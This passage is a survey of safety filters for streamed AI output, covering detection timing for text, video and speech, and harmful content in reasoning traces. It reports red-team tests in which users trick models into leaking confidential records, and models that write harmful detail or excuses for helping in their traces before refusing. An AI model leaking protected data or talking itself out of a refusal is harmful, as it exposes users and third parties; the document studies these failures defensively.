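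An alarm is "on time" if it comes at any point up to the end of the first harmful sentence. Kavumba and colleagues chose this deadline because harmful sentences often begin with neutral words and the labels don't mark where those words stop. The deadline is reasonable given the labels, but an on-time alarm can still come after the user has received most of a harmful sentence. The average sentence in FineHarm's harmful answers has about 20 words, or roughly 26 tokens, which is more than enough to reveal a private address.

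The test also sets no earliest time for an alarm. An alarm at the first word of an answer counts as on time even if the harm starts much later, so a filter that flagged everything immediately would score 100%. The test can't measure false interruptions either, because every answer in it is harmful. StreamGuard's F1 score on this test, a standard measure that combines missed harm with false alarms, is 97.5. With no harmless answers to flag wrongly, F1 depends only on the detection rate, which is 95.1%: 2 × 0.951 / (1 + 0.951) = 0.975.

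Kavumba and colleagues therefore measured false interruptions separately, on harmless answers from XSTest, a benchmark whose harmless items resemble dangerous ones. They also tried training StreamGuard on the highest or lowest of the 16 scores instead of the average.

| Filter | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless XSTest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, average score | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
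| StreamGuard, highest score | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, lowest score | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (8B, strict) | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

Training StreamGuard on the highest score made it quicker but increased its false interruptions by half. When trained on the average score, its on-time rate was 2.7 percentage points higher than Qwen3Guard-Stream's, a modest gain of about 22 answers, with almost the same rate of false interruptions.

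Size made little difference to the timing. A version of StreamGuard with one billion parameters, an eighth as many as the largest, was on time in 92.9% of cases, though it flagged 6.3% of the harmless answers, more than the largest version did. If a much smaller filter does about as well on timing, the timing test is probably too easy to separate good filters from very good ones.

### ToRA and the cost of fewer false alarms

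ToRA is a filter for models that run on a user's computer. It adds a small set of weights to the upper half of the model, so that one pass produces both the next token and a safety score. On a small Qwen model, ToRA added 3.5% to the time per token, while running Qwen3Guard-Stream alongside the model added 86%.

Zibakhsh and colleagues compared ToRA with Qwen3Guard-Stream and SingProbe at equal false-alarm limits. They set each filter's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of 1,703 harmless answers (about 85), then repeated the test with a limit of 1% (17 answers). This is fairer than comparing filters at their default settings, where one may look faster only because it interrupts more harmless text.

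The table gives the results on the same 813 harmful answers. The last column shows how often the filters flagged a different set of harmless answers, from the public collection BeaverTails.

| Filter and budget | Harmful answers detected | First alarm inside the labelled span | Median delay | Harmless BeaverTails answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToRA, 5% | 83.6% | 75.6% | 5 tokens | 8.3% |
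| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 5% | 84.7% | 77.1% | 7 tokens | 8.6% |
| SingProbe, 5% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 7 tokens | 4.8% |
| ToRA, 1% | 59.5% | 50.2% | 8.3 tokens | 1.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 1% | 61.0% | 43.3% | 17 tokens | 1.9% |
| SingProbe, 1% | 48.5% | 37.0% | 12 tokens | 1.3% |

ToRA was the fastest at both budgets, but part of its lead comes from its alarm rule. ToRA raises an alarm at the first token above its threshold, whereas Qwen3Guard-Stream waits for two unsafe tokens in a row.

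Detection rates affect how much harmful text users see more than the short median delays do. If every missed answer showed the user 160 harmful tokens, and every detected one showed as many as ToRA's median delay, average exposure would be about 30 tokens per harmful answer at the 5% false-alarm budget and 70 at the 1% budget. Treating the median as an average is crude, but a better estimate of the delay would hardly change these figures because missed answers account for so much of the exposure. Lowering the budget from 5% to 1% would more than double exposure, even though it adds only about three tokens to the median delay.

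A threshold that keeps false alarms within a limit on one collection of text may exceed that limit on another. With the limit set at 5%, ToRA and Qwen3Guard-Stream both flagged more than 8% of the harmless BeaverTails answers. An operator would therefore have to set the threshold using text from its own service.

Zibakhsh and colleagues also trained two versions of ToRA, one with a safety label only at the end of each answer and one with labels at 128 additional points. The two versions classified complete answers about equally well, with F1 scores near 81.5, so a test on complete answers would not have distinguished them. During streaming, however, the version trained with only end labels detected 19.9% of harmful answers at the 5% budget, compared with 83.5% for the other.

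The training labels also affected speed. Zibakhsh and colleagues used Qwen3Guard-Stream to find where the harmful content began in each harmful training answer. In a single trial run without these onset labels, ToRA detected 85.0% of harmful answers, slightly more than with them, but its median delay was 25 tokens.

ToRA therefore learned where harm begins from one of the filters it was compared with, and it may repeat that filter's mistakes. The order changed on SingStreamBench, where SingProbe came first with a whole-answer AUC of 0.986, followed by Qwen3Guard-Stream with 0.945 and ToRA with 0.928. Zibakhsh and colleagues point out that the onset labels there came from the same language model that annotated SingProbe's training data. Each filter may do best on tests whose labels resemble its training labels.

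### Four other results

Researchers have timed several other filters, each with a different measure.

| Filter | Test text | Timing result | Counted from | Harmless answers interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor (Li and colleagues) | FineHarm | Needs the first 18% of an answer's tokens on average | Start of the answer | 2–4%, depending on its size |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*) | 813 answers | First alarm inside the labelled sentence in about 86% | Labelled sentence | Not part of the timing test |
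| NExT-Guard (*NExT-Guard*) | 300 answers with labelled tokens | Alarms come close to the labelled onsets overall | Position as a share of answer length | Not part of the timing test |
| SentGuard (Yu and colleagues) | Five benchmarks | Detects 90.5% within two sentences | Start of the answer | 7.4% |

The Streaming Content Monitor's 18% figure is a poor measure of how much harmful text users see. The harmful answers in FineHarm average about 416 words, so 18% is about 75 words. The user would have received about 75 words of harmful text if the harm started at the first word, but only about six if it started at word 70.

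Li and colleagues also showed that a filter trained on complete answers can fail on partial ones. A seven-billion-parameter model they trained on complete answers wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless answers when it checked them in full, and 37% when it checked the same answers as the text arrived. The version of the Streaming Content Monitor built on the same model flagged about 2%. An operator who runs an ordinary filter on streamed text could therefore interrupt more than a third of harmless answers.

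As Li and colleagues raised the threshold for stopping an answer from one harmful token to ten, the share of alarms that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%.

Qwen3Guard-Stream did worse on text that included reasoning, detecting unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 66.8% of the 569 cases. At 25 tokens a second, 128 tokens take about five seconds to appear. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* attributes the weaker result to the informal, unstructured style of reasoning traces.

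In *NExT-Guard*'s tests, Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to stop answers too early. NExT-Guard's own alarms followed a pattern much closer to the labels of annotators, who had marked the tokens that contained explicitly risky content.

This comparison has two limitations. The researchers chose answers whose harmful parts were easy to locate. They also compared the overall spread of alarms with the overall spread of onsets, so a filter that was early on some answers and late on others could still look accurate. Separately, an alarm before the first explicit token isn't always a mistake. If an answer has just promised to explain how to poison someone, most operators would want to stop it there.

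Other early alarms are plainly mistakes. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, give the example of advice on preventing overdoses, which a filter may stop at the word "overdose" because it doesn't yet have the rest of the sentence. They tested filters on four benchmarks of harmless requests that look risky. The smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model wrongly blocked 28% on average, and half on one benchmark. The largest wrongly blocked 11% on average.

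Wang and colleagues reduced the average rate of wrongful blocking to 7% by adding a second step to the filter. When the filter flags a token, another component predicts how the answer is likely to continue, and this prediction is used to check the answer again. The system blocks the answer only if both steps classify it as unsafe. The model keeps writing during the second step, so if a service releases text immediately, users may see more of a harmful answer before it is blocked.

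### Why the figures cannot be ranked

StreamGuard's 92.6%, SentGuard's 90.5% and Qwen3Guard-Stream's 86% are not directly comparable because they measure different things. StreamGuard's figure counts any alarm up to the end of the first harmful sentence. SentGuard's counts alarms in the first two sentences of an answer, wherever the harm begins. Qwen3Guard-Stream's counts only cases where the first alarm falls inside the labelled sentence, so a premature alarm counts against the filter.

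Two groups ran the smallest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream on the same 813 answers. Kavumba and colleagues used its strict setting and found that it detected 90.4%, counting both on-time and late alarms. Zibakhsh and colleagues found that it detected 84.7% or 61.0%, depending on the false-alarm rate they allowed. The results varied by almost 30 percentage points with the threshold and alarm rule, which is far larger than most of the gaps between rival filters.

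When a filter first flags an answer also depends on the text it is tested on. Yu and colleagues found that the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream first flagged harmful answers at sentence 1.5, on average, on the Safe-RLHF benchmark and at sentence 13.2 on the WildGuardTest benchmark. They counted from the start of the answer, so the second figure could reflect a slow filter, harm that starts later, or both.

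False-interruption rates vary even more. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report*, SingProbe flagged between 0.01% and 0.04% of harmless answers to maths, programming and general-knowledge questions, and the best versions of Qwen3Guard-Stream did about as well. Wang and colleagues found rates of 11% and 28% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, which are hundreds of times higher because their questions were chosen to look dangerous. Most services get both kinds of question, so how often their users see a harmless answer interrupted depends on the mix.

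A valid comparison needs the same answers, onset labels and alarm rule, and thresholds that produce the same rate of false interruptions. Zibakhsh and colleagues come closest, although the alarm rules differ. Their ranking holds only for one small model and one set of labels.

### How early onsets flatter filters

The labelled harm is in the first sentence of 91% of the 813 Qwen3GuardTest answers. A filter can do well on such a test without locating the harm, by raising an alarm as soon as it detects a dangerous request or an answer that begins with something like "Sure, here is how".

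The same filter could fail in two ways on an answer with a long, harmless opening. It might stop the answer at once, as before, and withhold text that the user could safely have read. Or a disclaimer at the start might make it react slowly to the harmful text that follows. Tiers 3 and 5 of SingStreamBench test for these failures.

Li and colleagues argue that FineHarm avoids the problem because its harmful words are spread roughly evenly through the answers. But that spread covers all the harmful words, not just the first in each answer, and an answer that is harmful from its first word to its last would also have an even spread. The Streaming Content Monitor caught about half of FineHarm's harmful answers within their first tenth, which suggests that many of them either turn harmful early or contain early signs that they will.

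Early onsets may be realistic for blunt requests, because when a model complies with a request for instructions, the harm will often start within a sentence or two. Early onsets are less realistic for a long answer that discusses a topic responsibly before turning harmful, or for a reply to several questions of which only the last is dangerous. A detection rate measured mostly on early-onset data is weak evidence about those cases, so it makes sense to report results separately for answers that turn harmful late.

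### What stored text leaves out

A replay of a stored answer measures how much text a filter needs before it raises an alarm. The stored answer doesn't go through the several steps between that alarm and the user's screen.

Most timing tests run the filter after every token or sentence, but a real service may run it less often. In the earlier worked example, a filter with a five-token delay could have flagged the output after six harmful tokens if it had checked every token. Because it checked only at token 200, the user received 80 harmful tokens.

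A replay also leaves out the slow stop signals and hold-back buffers that the exposure formula includes. The same laboratory result could therefore mean no exposure in a product with a long enough buffer and exposure of 80 tokens in another.

Network conditions also complicate these tests, since tokens can arrive in bursts. A user might receive 30 tokens at once after a pause, including some that the server sent just before the alarm.

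Replaying existing answers poses a less obvious problem for filters that read a model's activations, such as SingProbe and ToRA, because the model is usually reading an answer that another model wrote. Zibakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that they replayed existing responses, and note that the filter still receives the same sequence of tokens. That is sufficient for a filter that reads only text, but a model's activations might differ between harmful text it was given and harmful text it generated itself, for instance after a jailbreak. Ant Group measured false alarms on answers the model had just generated, but only for ordinary questions. An equivalent test of detection delay would need harmful answers generated by the monitored model.

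## An experiment on live video generation

Cao and colleagues had the monitored model generate 599 short clips and counted the harmful frames a viewer would have seen under each of several defences. With no defence, requests for harmful scenes produced an average of 46.25 harmful frames out of 81. Checking every chunk with a video model cut this average to 0.91, and a method that checked far fewer chunks cut it to 2.35.

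### How the generator makes and releases a clip

The main generator, Self-Forcing, is a small open model that makes each clip in seven chunks. For each chunk, it takes four steps to turn random noise into a compressed version of the next few frames, which a decoder then turns into pictures. Every chunk after the first lasts three-quarters of a second. The generator also stores some of its internal calculations from earlier chunks and uses them to make the next one, which keeps people and places consistent.

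A harmful chunk can't be taken back once a viewer has seen it. It also influences later chunks through these stored calculations, even if the request changes.

Cao and colleagues tried to repair streams instead of stopping them. When an alarm went off, they went back to the state before the flagged chunk and regenerated the chunk while steering the generator's activations away from harmful content. This lowered average exposure only from 46.25 frames to 40.74. Also switching to a safe request lowered it to 36.03, whereas stopping the stream lowered it to about six.

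The score that had triggered the alarm fell back below its threshold in 88% of the repairs that changed only the activations. A tester relying on that score would have thought the repairs had worked, even though most of the harmful frames remained.

### Harm that no single frame shows

A hand near a stove or a person stepping over a railing can look harmless in a still picture, and the danger may become clear only from what happens next. Cao, Guo and colleagues found in *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026) that 110 people would block 70.6% of a set of harmful clips but only 16.0% of the same clips with their frames shuffled. A filter that scores each frame separately and keeps the highest score gives both versions the same result.

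The streaming experiment therefore included dangerous sequences of actions as one of its four categories of harm, along with pornography, violence and disturbing imagery.

### The streams and the harm judge

Of the 599 requests, 374 asked for harmful scenes and 225 for ordinary ones. About half of the harmful requests began with an ordinary scene and turned harmful later. The exposure averages cover all 374 harmful requests, including 82 whose clips never showed anything the judge considered harmful. For the other 292, the undefended generator showed an average of about 59 harmful frames, or almost four seconds of video.

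The researchers fixed the random numbers behind each clip, so a stopped stream exactly matched the beginning of the full one. They could therefore use a single set of recordings to calculate what most defences would have let through. As a check, they ran three of the stopping methods live and got identical results.

An automatic judge identified harmful frames using four tests of single frames and a video-language model, which answers questions about a short clip. A chunk counted as harmful if the score from any of these five tests crossed its threshold. The researchers set the thresholds so that the judge would flag about 1% of chunks from harmless clips.

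To check the judge, 50 people labelled 790 chunks without seeing the requests or the judge's decisions. The sample contained every chunk from 70 complete clips, plus 150 chunks that the judge had flagged and 150 that it had not. At least three people rated each chunk as safe, arguable or harmful, and the majority rating became its label.

If arguable chunks count as harmful, the judge's precision is 96.1%, so people agreed with nearly all its harmful labels. Its recall is 82.8%, so it missed about one in six harmful chunks. If arguable chunks count as safe, precision falls to 81.4% and recall rises to 87.1%.

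People saw each chunk as six still frames in one picture. That is probably enough to recognise nudity or gore, but it may hide harm that depends on movement. Cao and colleagues say the judge is weakest on dangerous sequences of actions, so the exposure figures for that category are the least certain.

Another weakness of the judge is that it uses the same video model as the two most effective defences that check the video itself. If that model fails to recognise some kind of harm, those defences may let it through and the judge may fail to count it.

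Cao and colleagues therefore relabelled all the chunks with SafeWatch-8B, a separately trained safety model. The table compares the results with the original judge's. SafeWatch-8B flagged fewer chunks at its normal setting, so the researchers also tried a stricter setting, at which it flagged harmless clips at the same rate as the judge.

| Source of the labels | No defence | Random checks | Selective checks |
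|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 46.25 frames | 37.20 | 2.35 |
| SafeWatch-8B, normal setting | 28.84 | 21.92 | 0.66 |
| SafeWatch-8B, stricter setting | 61.29 | 52.70 | 9.85 |
| People, on 70 complete clips | 48.6 | 39.1 | 3.1 |

The defences rank in the same order in every row, but the exposure left by selective checks ranges from less than one frame to almost ten. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of which defence works best than of how many harmful frames a viewer would see.

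### What each defence let through

The next table gives the original judge's results. The image moderator examined individual frames, either two or sixteen per second. The video model examined a whole chunk at a time. In the last two rows, a small program scored the generator's activations and, depending on the row, either stopped the stream by itself or called the video model to check a suspicious chunk.

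| Defence | Harmful frames shown, on average | Harmless streams interrupted | Frames checked per harmless stream | Checking time per stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0% | 0 | None |
| Image moderator, 2 frames a second | 12.10 | 0.9% | 11.0 | 2.24 seconds |
| Image moderator, 16 frames a second | 9.36 | 1.3% | 80.3 | 4.55 seconds |
| Video model, every chunk | 0.91 | 1.8% | 80.1 | 1.85 seconds |
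| Video model, random chunks | 37.20 | 0.9% | 4.8 | Not reported |
| Internal score alone | 6.61 | 4.4% | 0 | Almost none |
| Internal score, then video model | 2.35 | 0.4% | 5.3 | 0.56 seconds |

Checking eight times as many frames improved the image moderator's result by less than three frames. The image moderator checked chunks after release, while the video model checked them before, but this difference in timing accounts for only about two frames of the gap between their results.

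The number of frames checked is a poor guide to computing time. The image moderator checked only two frames a second, but its tests took 2.46 seconds per chunk, compared with 0.32 seconds for the video model, which ran on every chunk.

Exposure also varied between viewers, which the averages don't show. When the internal score and the video model were used together, 81% of the streams from harmful requests showed no harmful frames. The other 19% showed about 12 each, roughly one full chunk, which brought the average to 2.35.

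The false-interruption rates are less informative because the test had only 225 harmless streams. The video model interrupted four of them when it checked every chunk and one when it checked only chunks selected by the internal score. Cao and colleagues say differences this small could be due to chance. Relying on the internal score alone led to ten interruptions, which is a clearer disadvantage.

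### Spending a small checking budget

The selective method saves work because the internal score uses activations the generator has already calculated. Scoring a chunk takes 1.8 milliseconds. If the score is below a threshold, the system releases the chunk. Otherwise, it holds the chunk while the video model examines it, then either releases it or stops the stream.

The operator can set the first threshold low without interrupting many viewers because the video model can clear false alarms. Harmless streams averaged 0.44 checks across their seven chunks, with a total delay of 0.14 seconds per stream.

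Random checks added about the same overhead on harmless streams but reduced exposure by only nine frames. Because there were so few of them, they usually missed the first harmful chunk and often missed every harmful chunk in a stream.

The comparison favors the selective method slightly less than it appears to, because Cao and colleagues matched the amount of checking only on harmless streams. On harmful requests, the selective method examined 21.7 frames per stream and the random method 4.3. When random checking examined about as many frames of the harmful streams (21.4), it left 7.69 harmful frames. That is still three times as many as the selective method left, and it required eight times as much checking on harmless streams. For a service with mostly harmless traffic, the amount of checking on those streams matters most.

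An operator can reduce exposure further by running more checks. Raising the budget from 5.3 to 19.5 frames per harmless stream cut exposure from 2.35 frames to 1.06. A budget of 40.3 frames gave the same result as checking every chunk, which required twice the budget.

Checking only the start of a stream worked badly when the harm came later. When requests for violence began with an ordinary scene, it left 32.34 harmful frames, compared with 3.71 for the selective method.

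The researchers also tested clips three times as long, on which the undefended generator showed 134.01 harmful frames. The selective method reduced this to 8.78 when it checked 6.7 frames per harmless stream, and to 3.76 when it checked 19.7. Checking every chunk reduced it to 2.09. Operators of longer streams may therefore need to check more frames per stream to keep exposure low.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a similar benefit from selective checking of text and images. When a fast filter referred the half of cases where its confidence was lowest to another check, its error rate on the remaining half fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. The 5.5% figure excludes any errors in the referred cases, so it doesn't measure the whole system's accuracy.

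### Why the prompt filter scored zero

A prompt filter reads the request before the generator starts. Cao and colleagues tested one by asking a video-language model whether to refuse each request. It blocked 366 of the 374 harmful requests and none of the 225 harmless ones. The eight harmful requests it accepted produced nothing the judge flagged, so exposure was zero. The filter took only 0.04 seconds per request.

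Every harmful request in this test named the harm explicitly, which made it easy to filter. The researchers also wrote 509 requests that did not name any harm. Some implied it, while 130 were for ordinary footage of subjects such as amateur boxing or a slaughterhouse. The filter blocked only 21.8% of the 509. When the generator ran without a defence, the judge found harm in 21.2% of the resulting clips.

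The 130 ordinary requests show both ways a prompt filter can fail. The filter refused 20.8% of them, although they asked for nothing harmful. When nothing stopped the generator, it produced harmful footage for 23.8% of the 130. A filter that reads requests more carefully can't fully solve the second problem, because the generator adds harmful content that the request didn't ask for.

The researchers also tested the filter on a separate set of 154 requests, chosen because the filter had accepted them. Its exposure was 14.93 frames, the same as with no defence. The selection made this inevitable, but the result still shows how much the filter's perfect score depended on the original requests.

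The selective method also lost some of its advantage on the requests that did not name any harm. Across the 509 streams, it reduced exposure from 7.91 frames to 3.26, while the image moderator, checking two frames a second, reduced it to 2.08. Cao and colleagues explain that most of this harm was visible in single frames, while they had trained the internal score on requests that named the harm. Retraining the score on some of the new requests cut the selective method's exposure on the rest by just under a third.

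Interactive video creates another difficulty because a user can change the request while watching. In streams that switched to a harmful request partway through, the selective method only reduced exposure from 10.93 frames to 6.63, while checking every chunk reduced it to 1.48. The generator's stored calculations still reflected the harmless opening, so the pictures turned harmful before the internal score rose enough. A service could run its prompt filter on each new instruction, but the filter could still miss harm that an instruction did not name.

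### How far the results apply

All the generators in the experiment were small open models from one family. On LongLive, a separate streaming system in that family, the selective method reduced the number of harmful frames from 50.99 without a defence to 2.40. This suggests the method can work beyond the generator it was trained on, but a larger commercial model with a different design might produce harm that the internal score does not detect.

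The mix of requests was also artificial. More than 60% of the requests in the main test were for harmful content, so the average exposure can't be used as an estimate for ordinary customers.

The experiment also did not measure effects on viewers, who would see 12 harmful frames for only three-quarters of a second.

### Streamed speech

A voice assistant has a similar problem, since it can't take back words the user has already heard. The equivalent of exposure would be the number of words or seconds of harmful speech played before the filter stopped the assistant. OpenAI describes filters that can interrupt speech, but the descriptions below don't include this figure.

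In 2024, OpenAI used an early filter of this kind, a classifier that ran while GPT-4o was producing audio and blocked any voice outside an approved list (*GPT-4o System Card*, quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI reported that the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the approved voice in internal tests. It checked who the model sounded like, so the result doesn't measure how well such a filter catches harmful content.

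Later systems also check the model's speech. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) states that classifiers monitor live sessions and can halt some conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes a voice model whose safeguards can interrupt a response, play a spoken safety message or end the call. In the card's main safety tests, OpenAI generated a response to each recorded or synthetic request and scored whether the response was safe. The card does not report how much harmful speech a user would hear before an interruption. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index lists a later card, for GPT-Live-1.1.

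The time a speech filter takes to run may be only a small part of the problem. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) estimates that transcribing speech and then checking the text adds 250 to 320 milliseconds, which is less than one word at an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute. A filter that needed another sentence to recognise the harm would let far more through.

The closest measurement of timing in speech concerns when a model starts talking. In *When Intent Arrives Late*, Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested four models that can listen and speak at the same time. They used synthetic speech to create 98 pairs of requests that began with the same words, but one ended harmlessly and the other harmfully. They inserted a pause before the wording diverged to measure how often a model began answering before the request's ending was spoken.

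Without a pause, the models answered too early in at most 4% of sessions. With a 1.5-second pause, the rate ranged from 36% for Moshi to 96% for FLM-Audio. When Xiao and colleagues moved the pause to after the harmful purpose was clear, on a subset of 25 pairs, the rate stayed between 0% and 4%. The early answers therefore depended on where the pause came as well as how long it was.

Three of the models also became more likely to help with the harmful request when the pause came before the endings split. VoiceChat-11B, the most cautious, went from helping with 3% of harmful requests to 12%, while the share of harmless requests it helped with barely changed. FLM-Audio became less likely to help with either kind.

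Xiao and colleagues did not test an output filter or measure when the harmful words occurred. An early answer might contain only "Sure, I can help with that", which is harmless whatever the user says next. But their results show that a voice service can't always rely on checking the full request before the model responds, because the model may start speaking before the user has finished.

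## Studies of harmful content in reasoning traces

A model can write dangerous detail in its reasoning trace and then refuse the request in its final answer. If the product displays the trace, the user has already received that detail, but an evaluation that checks only the final answer records a safe refusal. This can happen even without an output filter, because the model itself produces the refusal.

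Estimates of how often harmful content appears only in the trace depend heavily on the prompts and the definition of harm. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found severe harm in the trace but not in the answer for 0.02% to 3.05% of prompts, depending on the model. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) tested whether models would keep personal records confidential. In 3% to 49% of replies, protected information appeared only in the trace.

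### How a refusal can follow harmful reasoning

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, give an example from their tests of DeepSeek's R1 models. A user asked how to break into the United Nations' computer networks. In its reasoning trace, the model suggested phishing emails, then an attack through an outside supplier. It noted that the request was illegal only after making these suggestions, and its answer was a one-line refusal.

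Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that a chat model that doesn't reason first has to decide whether to refuse before it writes its first word. A reasoning model can write at length before it decides. They found that the trace influences this decision in four open models. When they fixed a particular trace, the model's choice between refusing and helping varied much less. In models trained to imitate another model's output, small differences in the trace's first sentence could determine whether the model refused.

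*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) compares models' activations in reasoning traces that ended in refusal with those in traces that ended in help. The two groups were easy to tell apart at the first token, much harder through the middle, and easier again near the end. A filter that tried to predict the outcome halfway through would therefore have less evidence than one that waited until near the end. The comparison doesn't measure how harmful the text in the middle was.

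Training often does little to discourage harmful content in a model's reasoning trace. Developers mainly reward reasoning models for the accuracy and safety of their answers, according to *Reasoning Shield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Under such a scheme, a model that lists poisons in its trace before refusing would receive the same reward as one that refuses immediately.

### How often an unsafe trace precedes a safe answer

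Even when researchers report only separate totals for traces and answers, readers can calculate the minimum share of prompts that produced an unsafe trace followed by a safe answer. On one set of jailbreak prompts, Zhou and colleagues rated 33.2% of DeepSeek-R1's answers safe but only 18.9% of its traces, so the minimum is the difference, 14.3%. On three other sets, the minimum ranged from 2.6% to 10.7%.

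The method is less useful for the dataset in *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave each of 1,993 English and Chinese prompts to four models and kept 5,000 complete sets of prompt, trace and answer. Judges labelled 46% of the traces and 45% of the answers unsafe, so the share of sets with an unsafe trace and a safe answer could be anywhere from 1% to 46%. Two of the four models were also versions edited to stop them refusing, so the totals don't represent ordinary products.

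Li, Hou and colleagues counted the combinations by sending about 41,000 prompts to each of 15 models. Two judge models scored every trace and answer from 1 to 5 on twenty safety principles, such as preventing physical harm and protecting privacy. The study classed a trace or answer as severe if its average score from the two judges was at least 4 on any principle. Three people also scored 80 samples, and the judge models agreed with them at least as well as the people agreed with one another.

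The table shows six of the models. The last column converts the first percentage into an approximate number of prompts.

| Model | Severe trace, safer answer | Safer trace, severe answer | Prompts with a severe trace and safer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 3.05% | 0.63% | 1,250 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.57% | 1.69% | 640 |
| Gemini-Pro-3.1 | 0.49% | 0.20% | 200 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.08% | 0.11% | 30 |
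| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.06% | 0.03% | 25 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.02% | 0.03% | 8 |

In six of the 15 models, a severe answer after a safer trace was more common than a safer answer after a severe trace. Scoring only the traces would miss those severe answers, just as scoring only the final answers misses harmful traces.

These percentages look small partly because they are shares of all prompts, many of which led to nothing severe. They can be much higher as shares of severe traces. In DeepMath-Zero-7B's traces, the worst score averaged 1.43 on a scale that starts at 1. A severe trace scores at least 3 points above that minimum, so at most 0.43 / 3, or about 14%, of the traces were severe. The 3.05% of prompts where a severe trace was followed by a safer answer therefore account for at least a fifth of the severe traces.

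The threshold may exaggerate some differences. If a trace scored 4 and its answer scored 3.5, only the answer would count as safe, although a reader might see little difference between them.

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models and found a more reassuring result: most of the reasoning stayed largely safe. When the reasoning became harmful, the answer usually became more harmful too, so evaluating only the final answer would have caught many of those cases.

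However, Kim and Kumar scored the text with OpenAI's Moderation API, a filter that Li, Wang and colleagues had found worse at recognising harm in traces than in answers. The filter may therefore have missed harm in some of the reasoning that looked safe.

### Confidential records that appear only in the trace

Otroshi Shahreza's experiment has a clearer test of harm, because a program can check whether a particular identity number appears in the text. Each of 90 scenarios gave the model invented records for three people and told it which of them was logged in. The model was not supposed to disclose the other two people's data, but the logged-in user tried to obtain it, for example by quoting a wrong social security number and asking the model to correct it.

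In one case, the 8-billion-parameter model Apertus wrote the correct number in its reasoning trace, then wrote that it must politely refuse, and did so. If the trace had been displayed, a dozen tokens of it would have given the attacker everything they had asked for.

Evaluating only final answers could make an increase in exposure look like an improvement. When Otroshi Shahreza turned reasoning on in Qwen3 8B, the share of answers that revealed protected data fell from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies revealed it in either the trace or the answer. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely revealed protected data in its answers, yet half of its replies contained some in the trace or the answer.

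Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning didn't significantly reduce these leaks in any model. An operator who displays traces therefore needs to add a check outside the model or keep the records out of the model's input.

### Harm to a reader and faulty reasoning

Studies of reasoning traces often combine two questions: whether the text would harm a reader, and whether it reveals something wrong with the model's reasoning. Harmful text counts as exposure only if it reaches someone, which can happen when a product displays the trace, a customer's employees read it in a log, or the system passes it to another program or a later conversation.

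*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels 56,931 sentences from 1,018 traces, which makes it possible to separate the two questions. Its sixteen labels describe what each sentence does in the model's reasoning. Ten of the labels count as harmful and cover 68.9% of the sentences.

| What the sentence does | Sentences | Share of all sentences | Could it harm a reader? |
|---|---|---|---|
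| Gives harmful technical knowledge, a workaround or advice on avoiding detection | 26,709 | 46.9% | Yes |
| Divides a harmful task into parts, or checks a harmful claim | 9,700 | 17.0% | Sometimes |
| Overrides a refusal or excuses helping | 2,820 | 5.0% | Usually not by itself |

A sentence such as "the user is probably a researcher, so I can help" may reveal a serious fault in the model's reasoning, but it gives a reader no dangerous information. Counting all ten labels as exposure would give 39,229 harmful sentences, while counting only the first row would give 26,709, almost a third fewer.

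The labels also depend on what the model does next. Kakkar and colleagues treat "this activity is illegal" as a sign of caution if the model then refuses, and as an empty disclaimer if it then helps. The distinction helps diagnose a model, but the sentence affects a reader the same way in both cases.

In about 70% of the HarmThoughts traces that reached harmful content, the five sentences before it contained neither a safety concern nor an excuse for helping. A filter that looked for reasons for dropping a refusal in the trace would therefore usually not trigger before the harmful content appeared. HarmThoughts can't show how common harmful traces are, because Kakkar and colleagues included only traces that an earlier study had labelled harmful or partly harmful.

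A trace can also be harmful to read even when the reasoning is useful. Kim and Kumar trained a small model, SEAR-1.5B, to explore how it might carry out a harmful request before giving a safe answer. Training rewarded more harmful traces, up to a cap, and safer answers. They report that this helped the model distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones that only looked dangerous, so it refused fewer of the harmless ones. A product that displayed SEAR's raw traces would show users harmful text, because the model was trained to produce it.

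Some judge models do not assess whether a trace could harm a reader. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) instructs its judge to predict from the trace whether the final response will be harmful, and not to classify the trace itself. A trace full of dangerous detail that clearly leads to a refusal should therefore get a "harmless" verdict. This verdict would be correct for the judge's task, but it can't be used to measure a reader's exposure to harmful content in the trace.

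### How well filters recognise harm in traces

Most output filters were trained on ordinary answers. Li, Wang and colleagues tested six of them on 800 answers and 800 reasoning traces, with roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe items. The table gives F1 scores for three of the filters, with the score on answers first and the score on traces second in each cell.

| Filter | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 3 |
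|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-4 | 45.3 / 23.0 | 34.9 / 18.9 | 44.7 / 29.3 |
| WildGuard | 53.9 / 21.4 | 65.3 / 52.7 | 67.3 / 53.4 |
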